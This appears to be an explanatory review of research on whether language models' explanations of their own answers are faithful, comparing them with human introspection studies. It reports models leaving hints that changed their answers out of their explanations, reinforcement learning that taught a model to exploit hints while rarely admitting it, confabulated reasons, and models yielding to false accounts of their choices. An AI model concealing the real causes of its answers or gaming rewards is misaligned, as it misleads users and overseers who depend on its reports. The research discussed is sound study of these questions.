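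Unlike the researchers, though, the model hasn't seen its answer without the hint. It has only the prompt, which may not be enough to determine that its answer would otherwise have been different. Leaving the professor's opinion out of the explanation would be much harder to defend if the user asked why the model chose B *rather than the answer it would have given without that opinion*.

### Explaining a choice that never happened

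People usually explain things that have already happened. In the September 2026 preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov created a case in which there was nothing to explain. He showed the models Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Later he asked which option they had chosen.

A model's internal state depends on the text so far. Shkolnikov's program wrote the reply "DONE" itself, so every repetition of the game had the same text and left the model in the same state. If the model had secretly chosen option 3 in one game and option 7 in another, those states would have differed. But when Shkolnikov asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options, so the difference between games arose only when the model answered.

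The models could keep to a secret choice that was stated in their instructions. When told that it was option 8, they later gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. Shkolnikov also let a model name an option at random and added its reply to the conversation. From then on, the model's answers agreed with that option about 99% of the time. When asked, it also gave reasons for the choice, although no choice had existed before it named the option. As people sometimes do, the model confabulated, which means it gave reasons that were not the cause, without intending to deceive.

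The experiment's wording encouraged confabulation. To collect explanations, Shkolnikov told the models to begin with "I chose index N because", where N was the option's number. A model that followed the instruction couldn't easily say that it had made no choice. Unlike some chatbots, the models also couldn't write down a choice in a private reasoning trace. The study had one author and tested only two models. But its central argument doesn't depend on how often either model confabulated, since identical states can't contain different choices.

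When Shkolnikov supplied a reason along with the secret choice, such as that the option was even-numbered, the models later gave that reason. A reader who saw only the two explanations could not tell the supplied reason from an invented one.

### Which failures come from human text?

Some of these failures would probably occur in a model that had never read a human explanation. The secret choice is the clearest case, because a program whose state depends only on the text so far cannot hold different choices after identical games. This would be true even if it had learned from weather records instead of human writing. But people who say they have picked a number usually have, so a model that learns from human text picks up the habit of answering as if it had made a choice.

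Training on checkable tasks can also make a model's explanations diverge from its behaviour. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that current methods reward the final answer but don't reward a model for valid steps or for admitting a shortcut. Young cites an example from Chen and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward. The training didn't reward the model for mentioning that it used the hints, and it did so in less than 2% of its traces.

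However, post-training can't be the only cause of unfaithful explanations. In the test with opposite questions, 3.25% of pairs were unfaithful for the base model Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 2.09% for the assistant Llama 3.3 70B. This fits the idea that models inherit the tendency from human text, but also the simpler idea that pretraining left the model with a bias towards answering yes or no, and its arguments followed from that. Comparing one pair of models from different releases isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

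In Young's tests, the models' traces acknowledged a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases and a Stanford professor in 53.9%. This seems to count against imitation, because people tend to be discreet about using a stolen key and few would be embarrassed to cite a professor. But the hint about the key included an explicit instruction to use the information, and Young did not run the same test on people.

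The addition case is the best evidence for imitation because the model described the method that schools teach. Without human text, its explanation might still have differed from its calculation, but nothing would have led it to describe that particular method. Researchers could test this by training two small models on the same sums and giving them worked explanations of different methods, carrying the 1 for one model and adding the tens first for the other. If both models calculated the same way internally but each described the method it had been trained on, their explanations would have come from the text. If each model's internal calculation also changed to match its explanation, the models would have learned how to add from the explanations, and the sceptics would be wrong about this case.

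## People also misreport their reasons

Supporters of the imitation hypothesis can accept most of what the sceptics say and count it as support. People also give reasons that had little to do with their choices. If people habitually explain themselves unreliably, we should expect a model that learns from human text to learn to do the same.

But this reply works only if the imitation hypothesis predicts models' misreports better than its rivals do. A model with no access to its own workings would get its reasons wrong whatever text it had learned from, so misreporting alone doesn't favour imitation. The details of the errors might, which is why it matters when people misreport their reasons and what they say instead.

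### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected it, nearly everyone said no.

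In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The expected answer was Tide. Across eight such tests, memorising the related words doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, although nearly all of them could remember the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

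People also reported influences that didn't exist. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from the novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the extract without the passage predicted almost the same effect when they were shown the passage afterwards.

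If people who hadn't experienced the supposed effect gave the same answer as people who thought they had, the second group probably wasn't remembering the effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour by choosing a cause that seems plausible, based on general theories about what influences people. These explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

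This gives the imitation hypothesis a plausible mechanism. Human writing is full of theories about why people do things, and a model could learn them and apply them to itself. Some datasets contain explanations that people wrote for their own labels. Tan uses Nisbett and Wilson's work to question whether these explanations describe how those people chose the labels.

However, the theory implies that people should usually be able to report the influence of a professor's opinion on their exam answers, because the opinion is noticeable and is a plausible reason for choosing an answer. If they can, the models that followed a professor's hint without mentioning it were not making a typically human mistake.

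Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in their studies. Some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In other cases, the influence the researchers planted may have been only one of several causes, and participants may have been right that another mattered more. The researchers also picked situations in which they expected participants to be wrong, although they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect.

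### What people can report

People answer some questions about their thinking more accurately than others. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that people who think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory. They attribute inaccurate reports to questions about things people never attended to, which people have to answer by inference instead of memory. A shopper may well remember feeling the fabric of each pair and hesitating between the last two, but she has no memory of position affecting her choice, so she has to guess whether it did.

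*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection on related grounds. It argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection is supposed to reveal only the process. The shopper could therefore accurately describe how she decided without knowing that position had affected her choice. This is a fair defence, but it concedes that introspection may not reveal causes, and someone who asks why she chose that pair usually wants to know the cause.

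More recent evidence also suggests that people know something about how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues report five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then said how they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer people's decision processes from their choices, and compared these with what people said. They present their results as challenging the view that people have little insight into their decisions. These results needn't contradict the stocking study, because people who compare homes probably attend to the rent and the location, while the shoppers apparently ignored the stockings' position.

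A model that resembled people should be fairly accurate about the considerations it had worked through, but miss influences that people don't normally think of as reasons.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In the stocking study, position clearly affected the shoppers as a group, but we can't tell which individuals it affected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual gives a false reason.

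An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped in the photograph the participant had *not* chosen, handed it over, and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting people who later said they had noticed something raised the total to no more than 26%. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones.

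The researchers call this choice blindness. Some participants justified the swapped choice by citing a feature that only the substituted face had. For example, a person who had chosen a blonde woman but was shown a dark-haired one might say he had picked her for her dark hair, which can't have been the reason. Others cited a feature that only the original face had, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn woman. On average, explanations of swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones, so a listener could not have used those qualities to tell them apart.

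*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. Choice blindness shows that ordinary people sometimes invent reasons without realising it, but not that they usually do, since the trick puts them in a situation that rarely arises. The 2005 paper draws no conclusion about the mechanism.

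### Swapped choices for people and models

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) comes closest to a single test of both people and models. Wu wanted to know whether the preference ratings used in post-training can be trusted. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better answer in each pair. In four cases, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice.

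The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One worker had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name, the "morning star", to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the worker praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Wu also sorted the 200 justifications by the answer they seemed to describe.

| What the justification described | Number | Share |
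|---|---|---|
| It objected that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer the worker had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer shown after the swap | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither answer clearly, as in "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Only 42 justifications clearly gave reasons for the wrong answer. The 69 that fitted the original answer suggest that many workers remembered something about their choice, even if they hadn't noticed the swap. Others may have noticed and said nothing, since nine workers who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire at the end. The share of swaps that drew no objection, 91%, therefore overstates how often people were fooled. The exact numbers are also uncertain because language models did the initial sorting, although someone then checked the classifications by hand.

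Fifteen language models compared 200 pairs of answers from the same dataset. After each model had chosen an answer and explained why, the experimenter congratulated it on choosing the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In an earlier pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called one answer "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same answer as direct and relevant after being told it had chosen that one.

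Wu then repeated the test but had the models first give only the letter of their choice. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate for false accounts rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six still rejected nearly every false account. Wu infers that some models had earlier rejected false accounts by comparing them with the reasons they had written, not by monitoring themselves.

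In another version, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The models switched answers in a median of 91.4% of trials. This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error had mixed in a false account of the choice for the other two. It is close to the 91% of swaps that people let pass, but the two figures measure different things, because a model can switch under pressure even if it can still identify its original choice.

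### Why the results are not comparable

The models could reread the whole exchange, including both answers and their own choice, while people saw a single answer with no label. The results therefore don't show that most models are much better than people at remembering their choices. A person with the same record would presumably catch nearly every false account too. Checking what was chosen also requires no insight into why it was chosen.

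The letter-only test didn't remove this advantage, because the letter remained in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 could have seen that it had answered B, but still accepted that it preferred A. It may have overlooked the letter, or it may have gone along with the user, which could have been easier with no earlier arguments to contradict. The test can't show which happened.

The false information also differed: people saw the wrong text and had to notice that they hadn't chosen it, while models received a false statement about which text they had preferred. To make the tests more alike, researchers would have to alter the model's own record. But people still have their memories when someone changes the page, and 69 of the justifications in Wu's study seem to have drawn on them. If someone rewrites a model's earlier reply and the model processes the conversation afresh, it has no separate memory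 of the original. It could notice a problem only if the new text didn't look like something it would have written.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to this design. While a model was writing an answer, the researchers replaced every "the" with an unrelated word and let the model continue. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B's answer about the number of days in a week contained the inserted word "Rowboat". The model wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!" and apologised for the mistake. A smaller Qwen model blamed the user for a similar substitution. These examples were chosen to illustrate particular reactions, so they don't show how often models respond this way. But the apology resembles choice blindness more than anything in Wu's main test does, because the model took responsibility for something it hadn't done and invented an intention to explain it.

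Models may also be attached to their own choices, as people are. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model was more likely to keep its earlier answer if it could see it. This effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the earlier answer to another model. The model then changed its answer in 33.2% of cases with the earlier one visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which was not a significant difference. This looks similar to how people defend choices they believe are theirs. But Wu's models readily abandoned their choices when a user disagreed, and Wu didn't put the same pressure on people. Training on human preferences may reward agreeing with the user, so models' readiness to give in could come from post-training even if their attachment came from human text.

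### Is "why" a request for a justification?

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) argues that critics expect the wrong thing from an explanation. Someone who asks "Why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make the answer make sense if they were true, not the sequence of internal activity that produced it. Models can give such reasons, and people don't report what their neurons did when they explain themselves either.

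This defends the model that claimed to have carried the 1, since the method it described works. But the worker's praise for the answer about Lucifer fails even as a justification, because that answer was not accurate. So does a shopper's claim that her stockings are better made than three identical pairs.

Tan gives a harder example, in which admissions officers justify a racial preference by citing grades. Poor grades may be a good reason to reject an applicant, but citing them is misleading if the officer admitted others with the same grades. The applicant wants to know what made the difference, not what the officer's neurons did, and the true answer would fit in one short sentence.

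Choi contrasts justifications with internal mechanisms, which leaves out answers that name a cause in ordinary words, such as an item's position on a table, an applicant's race or a professor's opinion. Even if nobody wants a printout of a model's calculations, that doesn't excuse leaving such causes out of its explanation.

We can also test whether people give wrong reasons because they misunderstand the question. If the shoppers had taken "why" as a request for a justification, they should have answered differently when the interviewer asked specifically about the effect of position, but they still denied it. Some may have been embarrassed, but they can't have thought the interviewer was asking only for a good reason to buy stockings. We could test a model similarly by asking whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, then comparing its reply with what it does when we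 remove the hint.

A mechanic can check a chatbot's reasons for diagnosing a flat battery without knowing how the chatbot arrived at the diagnosis. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore goes too far when it claims that even a justification that a user reads and trusts presupposes a causal link between the explanation and the decision. That link matters when the user can't check the reasons independently, or wants to know whether the model would treat another case the same way.

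### Do similar errors have a common origin?

People and language models can make similar errors when explaining themselves without those errors having a shared origin. If two pupils leave the same question blank, their teacher learns little about whether they worked from the same source. If they give the same peculiar wrong answer, one may have copied the other, or both may have used the same bad textbook. We should likewise separate failing to mention the real cause from giving a particular wrong reason in its place, because a shared wrong reason is better evidence of a common origin.

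People and models may fail to report the real cause of their behavior for different, independent reasons. Ericsson and Simon argue that people can't report a cause they never attended to. A model may fail to report the cause because pretraining rewards likely text, whether or not that text describes the model correctly.

A similar gap can appear in a system without anyone teaching it human misreports. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of a model learns to describe an internal state in English, and another learns to reconstruct the state from the description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a description can succeed by identifying the state even if it wrongly explains what the state does. They compare this to the gap between people's introspective reports and the processes behind their behaviour. The autoencoder's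 gap, though, comes from training that rewards accurate reconstruction.

The false reason given in place of the real one is better evidence of where the explanation came from, as with the school method in the addition case. The evidence would be stronger if models and people gave the same wrong reasons for many unrelated choices, especially if something different had influenced each of them.

Researchers could test this by having people and models choose between options in varying orders and explain their choices. A separate group of people would see the options and guess what reasons someone might give, as the students did with the missing passage from *Rabbit, Run*. Some of the influences tested should affect models but not people. If the models' explanations matched the guesses even then, the models would probably be using human theories of behaviour. If their mistakes followed no human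 pattern, that would count against imitation.

The experiment with two small models that could settle the addition case would also work here. Both models would learn to favour the last option, one from explanations that cite its position and the other from explanations that cite its quality. The model that cited position would also need to be tested with its bias removed, because if it still cited position, its earlier explanations were right only by luck.

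Neither experiment could show whether a model uses information about the real cause when it explains itself. *What Would Falsify It?* points out that when an explanation never mentions an influence, the model may not have used the influence while writing the explanation, or may have used it without naming it. More transcripts can't show which happened. Researchers would have to change the model's internal representation of the influence while keeping the written answer fixed, and see whether the explanation changed. They would need to repeat this many times because the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

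## The case that models can learn to report on themselves

Researchers have changed models' internal activity and examined how this affects what the models say about themselves. They have also given models preferences that nobody had written down, then asked the models to describe those preferences. Some of the answers contained correct information that the models could not have copied from human writing, which suggests that imitation does not fully explain them.

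### When a self-report counts as introspection

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. By this standard, "Because you mentioned that the headlights were dim" is introspective only if the mention of the headlights influenced the diagnosis and that influence helped produce the sentence. The sentence could be true without meeting the second condition.

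Comșa and Shanahan apply the criterion to two examples from Google's Gemini models. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps, from jotting down words to revision, and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it couldn't have done. Some other steps could loosely correspond to something real. For example, the rhymes in the first lines did make similar rhymes more likely later. But Comșa and Shanahan think the best explanation is that the model was mimicking the way people describe writing poems, so they don't count this as introspection.

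The other example is temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. People have no such setting, so a model can't describe its own by copying what people write about themselves. When asked directly, Gemini 1.0 Pro usually denied having a temperature. Comșa and Shanahan then had it write a sentence about elephants and judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low". At a high one, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

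They accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which affected the judgement. They did not measure how often the model was right, but they say it was sometimes wrong. Anyone who knew about temperature could have made the same judgement from the same sentence, though. A self-report would be more useful if it gave us information we couldn't get from the model's text.

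### Preferences chosen at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could do this. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth was shopping for a condo, for example, and Thor for a refrigerator. The options always differed in five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. The character then chose the option with the higher score:

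score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each x is the option's value on an attribute, rescaled so that square feet and decibels can be compared, and each w is that attribute's weight. As an invented example with only two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives size a weight of −60 and natural light a weight of 80. The last column shows the scores for someone who likes space as much as Macbeth dislikes it.

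| Option | Size | Light | Macbeth's score | Score if size had a weight of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condo A | 0.9 | 0.4 | −22 | 86 |
| Condo B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 30 | 66 |

Macbeth chooses B, while the person who likes space chooses A. A model that estimated Macbeth's weights from ordinary human tastes would get the sign of the first weight wrong. The researchers drew the weights at random, so a character was as likely to want a small condo as a large one, and knowing what people usually like didn't help.

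Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in all. The training examples never stated the weights. To check what the models had learned, the researchers had them make another 50 choices for each character and used a statistical model to estimate the weights behind those choices. These estimates correlated with the weights the researchers had drawn at 0.84 and 0.87.

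Then, in new conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a choice as each character and to report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't work out the weights from those. The table shows the correlations between the reported weights and the weights behind the choices.

| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
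| By the original models, before learning the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the original models answered the same questions, and their reports were almost unrelated to the weights that the trained models were using, so common sense wasn't enough to report those weights accurately. The trained models did much better, but a correlation of 0.54 means their reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

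The researchers trained the models further on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The reports now accounted for about 55% of the variation. The models had not memorised the answers, because each test used characters whose weights were left out of the training.

Plunkett and colleagues also tested the models on 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had not learned these characters' preferences from examples, so they had to choose by their own idea of what each character would like. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This suggests that the training taught them something more general, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers had not randomised these preferences. A model might have learned to state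 common human tastes more precisely, and its choices probably followed those tastes anyway. The researchers could have tested for this by checking whether another model's reports predicted the same choices equally well.

The researchers note that the trained models were about as accurate as people. The highest correlation in any study of people was about 0.80, reported by Morris and colleagues. The comparison is encouraging, but it is between the best human result and models that had practised on 50 or more sets of correct answers. Before that practice, the models scored clearly below the best human result.

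### Knowing about Macbeth

These results are hard to explain as mimicry of human self-description, because no human text gave the random weights assigned to Macbeth. But they don't show that the models observed themselves deciding. Plunkett and colleagues say that learning the choices may also have given the models a disposition to report the weights, without introspection.

After watching a friend choose between fifty pairs of condos, you might realise that she cares about light and dislikes large rooms. You could then use that knowledge to choose for her and to describe her tastes accurately, without having to observe your own thinking. The models could have done the same, since their training examples described what Macbeth would choose.

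In the addition case, the model's explanation came from schoolbooks, but no book explains why Macbeth dislikes large condos. The models did know what most people like, though, and may have mixed this with what they had learned about Macbeth in their reports. Checking whether their errors leaned towards ordinary tastes, such as by understating how much Macbeth disliked space, would help test this.

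### Do models know their own probabilities?

Other tests have found no sign that models have special access to information about themselves. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) took pairs of sentences that differed slightly, with only one of them grammatical, and measured directly how much more probability each model assigned to one than the other. They also asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer.

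If a model could access its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. But a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its answers might match its own probabilities best even without introspection. Song and colleagues therefore compared 21 models, including versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than this resemblance would predict.

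Most models judged grammar well by both methods, but the correlation between the two methods never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model. Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones did, and a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. Song and colleagues found the same when models chose the next word in news articles, Wikipedia pages, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

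This is good evidence that models don't routinely consult their own probabilities when answering questions about language. But a model could answer a question such as "Is this sentence acceptable in English?" from what it has read about grammar, without trying to report anything about itself. The models also hadn't been trained to report on themselves, and Plunkett and colleagues' models improved considerably with such training. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, proprietary models might do better.

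In a study by Binder and others, models learned to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions better than other models could. Song and colleagues object that the models may have differed in ways that made each one easier for itself to predict. Plunkett and colleagues note that a model could work out the answer it would give and then report some feature of it, such as its second letter. That would still be self-prediction, but it wouldn't tell a user why the model gave the answer.

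### Planting a concept

A more direct test is to add a concept to a model's internal activity and ask the model whether it detects it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several versions of Claude. A model's activity at any point is a long list of numbers. To find the pattern for text in capital letters, Lindsey recorded the activity for a prompt in capitals and subtracted the activity for a comparison prompt. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation to insert the concept.

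In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4.1 said that it did, and that the thought seemed to relate to loudness or shouting. When a concept was injected at the right strength and location, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and identified it about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models falsely reported an injected thought. So although the models missed most injected concepts, their reports of noticing one were evidence that it was there.

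Claude said it had noticed something before it had written anything that would reveal the concept, so it could not have been reading its own output, as Gemini could have been with its sentence about elephants. Lindsey requires that the internal state affect the report without passing through text the model has already written. The temperature example would therefore fail Lindsey's test, although Comșa and Shanahan accept it.

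Lindsey also wants to rule out a simpler mechanism. If researchers stimulate whatever makes a model say "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love". It might start the sentence normally and then be pushed into using that word. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed an injected thought, because a stronger tendency to say a word such as "shouting" doesn't explain why the model would say yes. Still, Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't directly show that the model represents its own thoughts. The model may also have confabulated other parts of its replies, such as its remark that the planted thought was "overly intense".

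Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell that someone has rewritten its reply. In this experiment, Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" as Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in Claude's internal activity before the inserted word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude therefore seems to have compared the word with its earlier internal activity. This gives models a way to detect some altered replies, but it also lets researchers make a model claim an intention it never had, much as choice-blindness experiments do with people.

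The ability to notice planted concepts seems to depend heavily on post-training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected these concepts best when acting as the assistants they had been trained to be, and concluded that the ability emerges mainly from post-training. This counts against the idea that models acquire it just by imitating human text, though pretraining may have created the internal machinery that post-training uses.

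### Noticing that something is wrong

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The models could often tell that something unusual had happened without being able to identify the concept involved. When they guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple.

This looks like a mixture of reporting and confabulation. The model's internal activity helps cause the claim that something is wrong, but the model then fills in a likely word for what the thought is about. A reader who saw "I notice a thought about apples" could not tell that only "I notice a thought" was well founded.

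In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. The first, which they call privileged access, is that the model uses information about its internal state that is not available from the input. The second is that the model represents that state as its own, rather than simply reacting to it. They argue that existing experiments have not established the second condition, and that some have not even established the first.

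Singh and colleagues criticise one type of experiment, in which researchers train a simple program to sort a model's internal activity into two groups. The researchers then show the model sentences labelled by group and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the labels just as well from the words alone, so the model may not need to know about its own activity to succeed. When they used groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always giving the more common label.

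Lindsey's experiment meets the condition of privileged access because the planted concept is not in the prompt. Singh and colleagues asked what the models were detecting. They added trials in which they planted nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with apples, for example, and that everything it wanted to say related to them. If the models could detect changes to their internal activity specifically, they should have been able to tell these trials from the ones with a planted concept.

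Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt was unusual. That mistake is understandable, because they could only choose between an injected thought and nothing unusual, and a strange prompt does change a model's internal activity. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Even then, neither model reliably distinguished injected thoughts from strange prompts. Llama did about as well as chance, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

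So these models may have a general mechanism that responds to anything odd, and may have learned to describe what it detects as an injected thought because the prompt suggested it. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might be better at telling injected thoughts from other oddities. They also say that passing their test wouldn't prove that a model represents its own states. A simple rule could make a model write "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too high. The report would be accurate and have the right cause, but the model wouldn't need to represent its own states to produce it.

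How much this matters depends on what we want from a self-report. A smoke alarm is useful even though it has no concept of smoke. Similarly, if a model reliably reported that a professor's opinion had changed its answer, users would benefit whether or not the model met Singh and colleagues' second condition. A general alarm is much less useful for that purpose because it doesn't identify whether the cause was the professor's opinion, an odd instruction or something else.

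### Putting internal activity into words

Researchers can also train a separate tool to describe what is happening in a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder, in which one copy of the model describes the internal activity and another tries to reconstruct that activity from the description.

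The researchers measure success as

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activity)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. The tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions preserve much of the information, though this doesn't mean 60–80% of their claims are true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 with the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The tool's description of the model's activity at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to be about a mouse, replacing "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and turned both versions back into numbers. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activity made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time.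 The description therefore captured something that influenced the rhyme.

The tool also helped the researchers find a fault in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples where someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. However, the descriptions contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions.

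Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld object that this claim is too strong. They imagine a description in which an internal state responds to words like "sorry" and the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the part about "sorry" is enough to identify the state, the part about softening bad news can be false.

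Šekrst and Geld also point out that the researchers tested how much individual claims about the text the model was reading contributed to recovery, but did not test claims about what the model was doing. False claims also did not become less common with training. Other methods have confirmed some claims about processing, though. When Claude ignored a tool's result and gave an answer it had worked out earlier, the autoencoder described this correctly and an attribution graph supported the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking them by other means.

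A specially trained copy of the chatbot writes these descriptions, and the chatbot doesn't see them when it answers a user, so they are not self-explanations in the ordinary sense. Human writing also shapes the descriptions, and they can use terms borrowed from it even though they are based on the model's internal activity. The copy learned English in pretraining, and the researchers first trained it on summaries of text written by Claude, because without this it produced nonsense.

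### A learned fact or a report on a process?

Plunkett and colleagues' experiment could be extended to test whether a model is remembering a fact or reporting how it made a particular decision. Suppose a model has learned to give natural light a weight of 80 when choosing condos for Macbeth. While it compares two condos, researchers could alter its internal activity to halve the effect of light, then ask how heavily it weighted light in that decision. The model's answer would still be about 80 if it relied on a learned fact about Macbeth, but should be about 40 if it was reporting on the process.

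The researchers would have to change the effect of light after the model had retrieved what it knew about Macbeth. Otherwise they might alter the learned fact itself, which would change both the choice and the report. They should also use pairs of condos for which the model would make the same choice before and after the change, so that it couldn't infer the change from its answer. Its reports about size and ceiling height should stay the same, since a model that detected only that something was wrong might lower all of its reports. Larger changes to the effect of light should also produce larger changes in the report about light.

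The opposite test would change what the model has read about Macbeth without changing its choices. Researchers could train it on statements that Macbeth doesn't care about light, then check that its choices still gave light a weight of 80. If the model then reported a weight near 0, it would be repeating what it had read. If it still reported 80, that would suggest its report depended on what drove its choices.

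A model that passed both tests would meet Comșa and Shanahan's criterion without having to read its own output. Singh and colleagues could still object that a direct link between the calculation and the reported number isn't a representation of the model's own thinking. But the model could report to a user how much the light had mattered in that decision, even when that contradicted its training text.

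## What a reader may infer from a model's explanation

Unlike researchers, a chatbot's user can't alter the model's internal activity to see whether its explanations change. The user usually has only the text, which looks much like something a person would write.

When people explain something, their listeners infer more than the speaker says. They assume that anything left out was obvious or minor, and that the stated reasons are the speaker's real ones. They take hesitation as a sign of doubt and fluency as a sign of knowledge. These inferences can be wrong about people too, as with the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings. Some of them have much less support when the explanation comes from a model.

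### Omissions, hesitation and fluency

If a friend says that Bert is wearing shorts because he is in Malta, we infer that Malta is warm. We can often read a model's explanation of the world the same way, because the writers it learned from also left out what their readers already knew. This is only a reasonable guess, since nobody has measured whether models and people leave out the same causes.

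When a model explains its own answer, a reader can't safely assume that a factor it doesn't mention played no part. Models often mention a hint in their reasoning traces but not in their answers, even when the hint changed the answer. So if a chatbot ranks one job applicant above another without mentioning age, age may still have affected the ranking.

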